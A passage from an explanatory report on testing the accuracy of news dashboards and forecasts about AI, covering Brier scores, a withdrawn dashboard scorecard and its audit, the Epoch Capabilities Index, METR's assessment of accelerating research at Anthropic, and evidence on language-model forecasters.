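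The matching rule was generous, because in a country with protests nearly every day, almost any forecast will match some protest within seven days. So the developers compared EMBERS with a simple program that based its forecasts on the rate of protests over the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality, and one point higher when a match also had to be within 300 kilometres. Its advantage was nearly half a point in unusually turbulent months, but the simple program did about as well in a fairly normal month such as November 2013.

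The lead times were long partly because organisers had announced some protests in advance, sometimes by weeks. EMBERS searched news sites, Twitter and Facebook for these announcements. Finding a published date is useful to an analyst, but it is easier than predicting an unannounced event. An AI dashboard could achieve a long lead time by listing launches that companies had already scheduled, so a test should score scheduled and unscheduled events separately.

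The end of a normal period is the hardest moment to forecast. In June 2013, a rise in bus fares set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. The 2014 paper says that EMBERS successfully forecast the rise and fall in the number of protests. Two years later, Muthiah and colleagues wrote more precisely that it had missed the initial rise and then forecast the protests' growth and spread. Both descriptions fit a chart in which forecast and actual protest counts rise together, but someone who wanted a warning would care most about the first few days.

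EMBERS included GDELT and ICEWS among its many inputs, so noisy event counts can contribute to a useful system as long as someone tests the final output.

### The Brier score and calibration

Precision and recall suit a program that says yes or no. If a dashboard gives probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast probability p and its outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

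Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes get the worst scores. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

That 0.25 is often a poor standard, because many events are much rarer than a coin toss landing heads. If a share r of the events happen, always forecasting r gives a Brier score of r(1 − r). For events that happen 2 percent of the time, that is about 0.02. A dashboard could advertise a Brier score of 0.02 for such events without being able to tell one from another. The Brier skill score makes the comparison directly:

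skill = 1 − Brier score / (r(1 − r))

Zero means the forecasts were no better than always forecasting the actual rate, r, and a negative value means they were worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecaster, who had to make the forecasts before anyone knew r.

EMBERS looks worse by this test than against its targets. Its developers reported 1 minus the squared error, so higher was better. Its scores at months 12, 24 and 36 were 0.72, 0.89 and 0.88, all above target, which are equivalent to Brier scores of 0.28, 0.11 and 0.12. Here an "event" is a forecast finding a match, so r is the precision. Always giving the precision as the probability would have scored better, at 0.24, 0.06 and 0.11. If both sets of figures cover the same forecasts, the individual probabilities added no measurable information beyond the overall success rate.

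Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, a tester groups forecasts into probability bands and compares the average forecast in each band with the share of events that happened. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving every event its long-run average rate, but those forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

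### World Monitor's withdrawn scorecard

World Monitor's forecasts are mostly about conflicts, markets and shipping, and appear in its general edition but not in Tech Monitor, so the scorecard doesn't test AI news. It is still useful because developers rarely try to measure the accuracy of dashboards like this. The probabilities come from fixed rules, sometimes blended with prices from prediction markets. Habib published these figures on July 22, 2026, and the numbers of events are calculated from his percentages.

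| Forecast probability | Forecasts | Average forecast | Events recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 4 | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| 10–20% | 2 | 11% | 0 | 0% |
| 30–40% | 4 | 33% | 1 | 25% |
| 40–50% | 9 | 43% | 2 | 22% |
| 50–60% | 8 | 54% | 1 | 13% |
| 60–70% | 5 | 62% | 1 | 20% |

The overall Brier score was 0.202, which Habib pointed out was modestly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. But the table contains five events in 32 forecasts, a rate of about 16 percent, and always forecasting 16 percent would have scored 0.13. Measured against that baseline, World Monitor's skill score is about −0.53. Nobody knew the rate in advance, so World Monitor couldn't be expected to score 0.13, but beating 0.25 was no achievement when most answers were no.

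The forecasts also look far too high. They average 41 percent, which implies about 13 events, but only five occurred. Habib described the system as overconfident between 40 and 70 percent. Each row alone is weak evidence, because one event in eight forecasts is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 47 percent. Together, the bottom three rows contain 22 forecasts averaging 51 percent, but only four events. If those forecasts had been well calibrated and independent, the chance of four or fewer events would have been less than 1 in 500.

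The more serious weakness, visible at the time, was that World Monitor had voided 92 of the 124 forecasts that had reached a result, or 74 percent, mostly because it couldn't settle the question. The score therefore covers only the 32 forecasts it marked as settled. These may not be representative, since a dramatic event may be easier to confirm than a quiet one. Habib published the number of voids and called reducing it the top priority.

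### What the audit found

The October audit showed that even the 32 results were unreliable. World Monitor's documentation explains several separate errors.

The scoring program couldn't read two of the feeds, those for cyberattacks and internet outages. Because it found no records in them, it marked the outcomes of those forecasts as "no", meaning that the event hadn't happened. In July, cyber forecasts had looked like the dashboard's strongest category, with a Brier score of 0.111 on 11 forecasts. Forecasts with moderately low probabilities score well when every outcome is marked "no", so this good score may have been due entirely to the error.

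Another 11 of the 32 forecasts were about infrastructure, the category that used the outage feed. They had the worst score, 0.286, which is what forecasts of around 53 percent would get if every answer were "no". The unreadable feeds may therefore have affected up to 22 of the 32 results. If so, much of the apparent overconfidence was also artificial, and the true rate of events could have been far above 16 percent. The skill score of −0.53 is calculated correctly from the published table, but it can't show how good the forecasts were.

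The program also counted some forecasts more than once, because it reopened finished ones when it reread its history. Counting duplicates makes a sample look larger than it is. For example, the estimate above of less than once in 500 depends on there being 22 separate forecasts.

Some forecasts were scored on a later probability instead of the one first published. Suppose a dashboard gives a ceasefire a 30 percent chance on Monday and raises this to 80 percent on Friday, when the parties are about to sign. If the ceasefire happens, Monday's forecast scores 0.49 and Friday's scores 0.04, where lower is better. Using Friday's score gives the dashboard credit for news that came out after its first forecast.

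In other cases, the program checked a price or risk score days after the deadline and used the value from the day of the check. A commodity may have been above the threshold on the deadline and below it three days later.

World Monitor had also used language models to judge questions that no data feed could settle. The audit found that the models' citations didn't support 14 of the 27 yes-or-no verdicts, and that one more was probably wrong. The program had picked articles that matched standard words in the question, and it hadn't excluded articles published after the deadline. World Monitor voided all 27 verdicts because its archive no longer held the articles needed to judge the questions again.

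Some forecast questions could have only one answer. One type of forecast came true if GPS jamming still affected at least three map cells a week later. In the Persian Gulf, the count never fell below 28 in 120 days of data, so a forecast there couldn't fail. "Will a major AI company release a model this quarter?" would be just as uninformative. Many such questions make a forecaster look accurate without testing any skill.

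After the corrections, only 19 of the 375 resolved forecasts that users had seen were not void as of October 8. The other 356, or 94.9 percent, were void. Including forecasts that World Monitor had made internally but never shown to users would have lowered the void rate to 71.1 percent, because those forecasts were rarely void. World Monitor now reports the higher, less flattering rate.

It has also adopted much better rules. It scores the first published probability, compares the Brier score with the actual rate of events, and treats repeated versions of one forecast as a single family. It won't publish scores until it has at least 30 families, including at least five that came true and five that didn't. These minimums are low, because with five events in 30, the 95 percent interval for the true rate would run from about 7 to 34 percent.

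Habib deserves credit for publishing the scorecard with its unflattering rows and for leaving the withdrawn figures online with a dated correction. A dashboard that has never published a scorecard could have the same errors without anyone noticing. An operator can catch some of these errors by testing the scoring program on a few past cases with known answers, including several events that did happen. For example, this test would have exposed a program that couldn't read the outage feed, because it would have returned "no" for a famous outage.

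### Outside reviews and a test for readers

Outside reviews also provide evidence, though they usually judge a dashboard's usefulness instead of measuring its error rates. For *I analyzed 38 "situation monitoring" dashboards. Here are the ones worth using*, Silverman (2026) tried the dashboards with journalists and researchers in mind and had an AI coding tool analyse and categorise them in parallel. He concluded that many give users only "the illusion" of being a high-end trader or analyst with the information needed to make decisions. He also found a few open-source ones appealing because users can adapt them.

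Oman Observer's *AI war dashboards give users a God's eye view* (2026), a version of the AFP report mentioned earlier, describes the sites as "info-rich but not always reliable". It reports that another dashboard, Monitor the Situation, displayed a breaking-news pin about unconfirmed reports of a drone strike on Dubai while more than 3,200 people were watching. Anyone testing the dashboard's accuracy would have to decide how to score that pin, which was correct if it claimed only that reports existed but possibly false if viewers took it to mean that a strike had happened. Habib told AFP that his own site was "just too much noise" without a way to extract the signals.

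Readers can estimate a dashboard's recall and precision with a small test. To estimate recall, they can list 20 AI events from the past month that they know about from primary sources, including some from outside the United States and some that got little attention, and search the dashboard for each. If it has only 10, its recall for events like these is probably between 30 and 70 percent, which is too low for the dashboard to be used for counts. If it has all 20, recall is probably above 84 percent. To check precision, they can pick 20 of the dashboard's entries at random and trace each to its original source.

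## Comparing news signals with benchmarks, official data and forecasts

A news dashboard can do well on every test described so far and still miss something important, because it records only what somebody has disclosed and somebody else has reported. People who follow AI also use capability indices, companies' internal evaluations, official records, surveys and forecasts. The table compares these methods.

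| Method | What it measures | Latency | Main blind spots | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News dashboards | Reported events and press attention | Minutes to days after disclosure | Unreleased models, levels of ability, slow trends | Few published tests, with very uneven results |
| Capability indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index | Performance on many benchmarks, on one scale | Days to weeks after a model's release | Unreleased models, work that benchmarks don't cover | Fit most well-covered benchmarks fairly closely |
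| Evaluations with access to internal data | Progress inside one company | Months | Other companies, and anything the company redacts | Too new to judge |
| Filings and official registers | Revenue, spending, laws, approvals | Same day for laws, weeks to months for accounts | Whatever no rule requires anyone to disclose | Strong on the facts they record |
| Expert surveys | Specialists' opinions | Months | Evidence that respondents haven't seen | Mixed, since knowing a subject doesn't make someone good at forecasting it |
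| Prediction markets and forecasting platforms | The probability of a defined event | Minutes to days after news | Questions that nobody has asked or can settle | The most thoroughly scored of the six |

### What news shows first

News is often faster than benchmarks or official data. On June 27, 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI would release Grok 4 just after July 4. Nobody outside xAI could yet have scored the model on a benchmark, and no filing would have mentioned it for months. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) shows how the announcement affected a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event occurs. The price of a contract on Grok 4's release before the end of the year rose until it implied a probability of 95 to 99 percent.

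News also covers more subjects than any other method. A capability index contains nothing about a new export rule, and an evaluator inside one company learns little about accidents at another. A dashboard can detect a story about regulation within minutes and then take the date and legal status from the official text. Public incidents often have no official text, so the press may be the only source.

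These advantages apply to events that happen on a particular day and that somebody has a reason to talk about, but not to a model's level of ability or a gradual change in the speed of progress.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress because leading models soon score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that most benchmarks reach this point, called saturation, within years or even months. The paper's solution, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark along with the ability of each model. It borrows this method from school examinations, which use it to compare students who took different exams.

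The index gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from published and internal test results, without using release dates or computing power. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

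On this scale, Claude Fable 5.2's 174 is 24 points above GPT-5, a bigger gap than the one between the two reference models. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 169, the previous record, so the earlier record holder would score 50 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 would score 60 percent if the benchmark's slope were 0.08, which is Epoch's estimate for a test called WeirdML, and 74 percent if it were 0.21, as for the original ARC-AGI. But the original ARC-AGI has a difficulty of only 145.4, so the earlier record holder's expected score there is 99.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2's is 99.8 percent. That benchmark alone would show almost no difference between the two models.

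The index has weaknesses of its own. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, so the index needs new, harder tests as models improve. It also reduces ability to one number, although companies train their models for different things. In the data Ho and colleagues used, Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Two models with the same index score can therefore differ a lot on the task a user cares about.

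High scores also don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Trends that never make a headline

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and the rate doubles to 30. After one month the leading model is only 1.25 points higher than it would have been, and after six months it is 7.5 points higher. If each model's score is uncertain by 3 points either way, nobody could see the change for the first two months, and confirming it would take several more model releases. Reporters would have no single event to cover as the moment the rate doubled.

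Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence in three of four capability measures that progress has sped up compared with a straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. The best explanation was that reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. A news archive could supply the release dates for this analysis but not the capability scores.

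Computing power is another slow trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. A reader who followed chip news would have seen huge deals announced in South Korea and the Gulf, and might have guessed a very different distribution.

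### What METR found inside Anthropic

Unreleased models are the largest blind spot, and in November 2026 outsiders got a partial view of how much they had been missing. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

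METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which also covers unreleased Anthropic models. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

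Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to messier work.

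Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this acceleration from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone were consistent with one sudden jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Adding the internal models made that reading untenable. The faster period began around October 2025, but METR published on November 5, 2026, so a dashboard that dated the acceleration by its news coverage would be about a year late.

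Some clues were already public, but in places that generate little news. Six weeks before METR's report, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A system card is a long technical document that a company publishes on a model's tests and risks. An article about the launch would probably lead with the model's new abilities, and a program that reads only feeds might miss the estimate.

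### How much weight redacted evidence can bear

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

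Readers can therefore examine the benchmark analysis but have to take the rest on trust. METR gave some grounds for that trust by disclosing the redactions, listing what it couldn't discuss, and reporting that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict then reviewed the member's work. However, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

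The company's own public statements were a worse guide. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. A dashboard that followed the usual rule of preferring the primary source would have recorded "less than 2" in August, which was defensible but much less informative than "about 2".

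The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

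That filing is excellent evidence of the company's position on November 10, but it can't show when the acceleration began. A dashboard therefore needs to record the date of the statement and, separately, a wide date range for the acceleration.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, substantially changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name METR's report as the biggest single reason. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group member with the earliest previous forecast had given this a 50 percent chance of arriving before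 2029.

The revision starts from METR's estimate that speed doubled, with about 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. If the causes multiply, AI contributed a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is the figure the group uses. This figure depends on METR's estimate. It would fall to about 1.3 with the all-developer estimate of 1.4 in place of the doubling, or to about 1.4 if AI accounted for only half of the doubling.

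The group's most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at under 4 percent. When a result this unlikely appears, either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose the prior probability of a speed-up that large is 4 percent, and an evaluator would report it 60 percent of the time if it were real. If the evaluator would also report it 10 percent of the time when it wasn't, the report raises the probability to only 20 percent. If the false-report rate is 2 percent, the probability rises to 56 percent. Redaction makes it hard for anyone outside METR to judge which false-report rate is closer to the truth.

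The group had other evidence too, and it checked the new date with several methods.

| Method | Forecast date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's existing model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gain per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
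| Extending the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The five dates are fairly close, but they aren't independent. Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's analysis of it, so an error in either would shift their dates together. Lifland and colleagues also note that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

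Within five days of METR's report, Lorica, Bot Mutiny, Mowshowitz, Brinsa and the AI Futures Project had all published articles saying that AI research was accelerating. All five discuss the same assessment, but a news dashboard could easily count them as separate evidence, which would repeat the error of counting copies of one story. The forecast revision is a real event, but it should be recorded as a change of opinion prompted mainly by METR's report.

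### How well people have forecast AI

The AI Futures Project has at least published enough numbers for others to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what happened in its first year. Progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75 percent. But in November, the group calculated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. These results can both be right, because the grading combined many measures and the November comparison used only one.

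The group's forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction with the news. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because of new results on how long a coding task AI can complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change. Measurements explain much of both the April and November revisions, and the largest shift followed data that no news-monitoring program could have collected.

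Experts closer to the data were surprised as well. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Expert surveys generally have this problem. A survey of AI researchers in September would have collected informed opinions, but few of the respondents would have seen Anthropic's internal scores.

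### Does reading the news improve forecasts?

Forecasts of near-term events are a better test of how useful news is, because the outcomes are soon known. Alur and colleagues built a forecasting program at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model each search for information and estimate a probability. Another model looks for disagreements among the ten and runs more searches to resolve them. A formula then moves the result away from 50 percent, because language models' estimates tend to be too close to it.

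In August 2025 they ran the program on open prediction markets, once with search and once without, and hid the market prices from it. By August 26, 64 of the markets had closed. On those, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so without search the program was confidently wrong much of the time. The market prices scored 0.111, which is too close to the program's 0.100 to tell from 64 questions which was more accurate.

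The size of the effect partly reflects the choice of questions. These markets closed within eleven days of the first forecasts, when the latest news had often nearly decided the outcome. On ForecastBench, a set of questions from markets and public datasets, search improved the score only from 0.123 to 0.114 (lower is better). The search method also mattered. When the program wrote three queries in advance and read the results, the score fell only to 0.122 with the weaker of two search services. Letting the program follow up on what it found worked better with both services. A fixed stream of headlines resembles searching with preset queries, which suggests that a dashboard helps a forecaster most as a starting point for more specific searches.

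Market prices already reflect much of the value of news. The results below are for the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets.

| Information used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model with neither search nor market price | 0.116 |
| Language model with the market price | 0.103 |
| The market price alone | 0.096 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 |
| Language model with search and the market price | 0.075 |

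A model given the market price but no news was less accurate than the price alone, so its own reasoning made the forecast worse. When the model could also search for news, it was more accurate than the price. On a harder set of 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, however, the market price was more accurate than the program, scoring 0.111 against 0.126 (lower is better). A mixture of about two thirds market and one third program still beat both, scoring 0.106. If the market gives an event a 60 percent chance and the program gives it 90, that mixture gives it 70.

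Dashboard users should check whether a prediction market covers a question before estimating the probability from headlines. Markets mostly cover questions with a clear answer and a near date, such as whether a company will release a model by June, and there is no market price for how fast an unreleased model is improving.

### When later information leaks into a test

Most of these results come from questions whose answers were already known, which can make a forecaster look better than it is. The tester has to give the program only information that was available on the forecast date. If a model was trained after the event, its training data may include the outcome, and telling it to ignore that information doesn't reliably work.

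Search creates a less obvious leak. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question from July 2024 about whether Alphabet's shares would reach $190 by December. The program searches for "Google stock price analysis" and the search service returns a page containing the answer. This can happen even if the service is set to exclude anything published after July, because websites update old articles without changing the date and search services often get dates wrong.

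A few leaked answers can change a test's conclusion. Suppose a program's true Brier score is 0.120, but it learns the outcome of one question in ten and answers those almost perfectly. Its measured score is then about 0.9 × 0.120, or 0.108. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.111 on one version of ForecastBench, so the leak would make a less accurate program appear to beat them.

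Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65 percent of their search results contained later information. The share of questions affected could be much higher, because a program reads many results for each one. If it read 20 and the leaks were independent, 28 percent of questions would have at least one leak. Most leaks probably wouldn't reveal the full answer, and the measured effect was small. When the researchers replaced the forecast with 50 percent on every question with five or more suspicious results, the score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. But the language model that looked for leaks had missed nine of the 25 in a hand-checked sample, so the effect could be somewhat larger. The live test is stronger evidence on this point because the outcomes weren't yet known when the forecasts were made.

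A test of whether a dashboard would have predicted past AI launches also has to use headlines saved at the time, because a fresh search of the archive will find pages that people edited afterwards.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a platform where people and bots enter probabilities for future events, avoids leaks by using only questions that are still open. In each quarter from the third of 2024 to the second of 2025, it compared a team of its best bots with a team of professional forecasters. The professionals won all four comparisons, three of them by a statistically significant margin. In May 2026, professionals were also ahead of individual bots on FutureEval, the platform's running leaderboard.

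Metaculus's comparisons conflict with the claim by Alur and colleagues that their Bridgewater program matched superforecasters, but the two results cover different questions, programs and people. The Bridgewater program matched superforecasters on past questions, and its small live test compared it with a market, not with superforecasters. Metaculus's comparisons are therefore stronger evidence about live forecasting, though most of them involve models from 2025 or earlier.

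The gap between language models and superforecasters may close. On ForecastBench's leaderboard in October 2025, the best language model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, extended the trend to estimate when they would reach parity. Its central estimate was November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. A similar projection from FutureEval gave June 2027. Both projections use models released before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If progress has sped up, as METR thinks, these dates could be too late.

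Metaculus also asked the makers of 39 bots in its autumn 2025 tournament how their bots worked. Bots that drew on more research services tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. The sample is small, so the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.12 to 0.65. The number of services may also partly reflect how much effort the makers put in. Prize-winning bots made about 28 language model calls per question, compared with seven for the others.

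The winners used an average of 1.75 research services and the others used one, so the survey suggests a benefit from adding a second or third way of searching. It does not support collecting thousands of feeds. No single service was consistently the best across three seasons, which is another reason to use more than one.

### Software to filter, people to judge

If programs read faster and professional forecasters judge better, it makes sense to divide the work between them. Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for signs of global catastrophes, does this. Its software searches large amounts of news for items that might matter, then experienced forecasters discuss these items and assign probabilities to the most serious possibilities. The group publishes the results in a regular brief.

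The forecasters strictly check what the software flags, so its filter can use a low threshold and miss less. They can also assess what an event changes, which is harder to automate than checking whether it happened. But they can't judge events the filter misses, and no filter can find undisclosed progress.

The Bridgewater experiments suggest how a team should combine its judgements. The simple average of ten forecasts scored 0.114 (lower scores are better). A language model that read all ten and picked the best scored 0.119, and one that read them and wrote its own estimate scored 0.117, because it tended to give too much weight to unusual opinions. A model that identified the disagreements and looked up the disputed facts scored 0.1125. Human teams may behave differently, but the procedure is easy to copy. Each forecaster writes down a probability before the discussion, the team checks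 the facts on which they differ, and the average stands unless the check turns up a good reason to change it.

A team can also test whether its news filter improves forecasts. For each question, forecasters record one probability before reading the week's filtered items and another afterwards, and the team scores both once the answer is known. If the average Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.13 over a hundred questions, reading the items probably helped. In a stricter test, a random half of the forecasters get the filtered news, while the other half can use only market prices and ordinary search. Any difference between the two groups' scores is then due to the dashboard rather than to news the forecasters would have found anyway.
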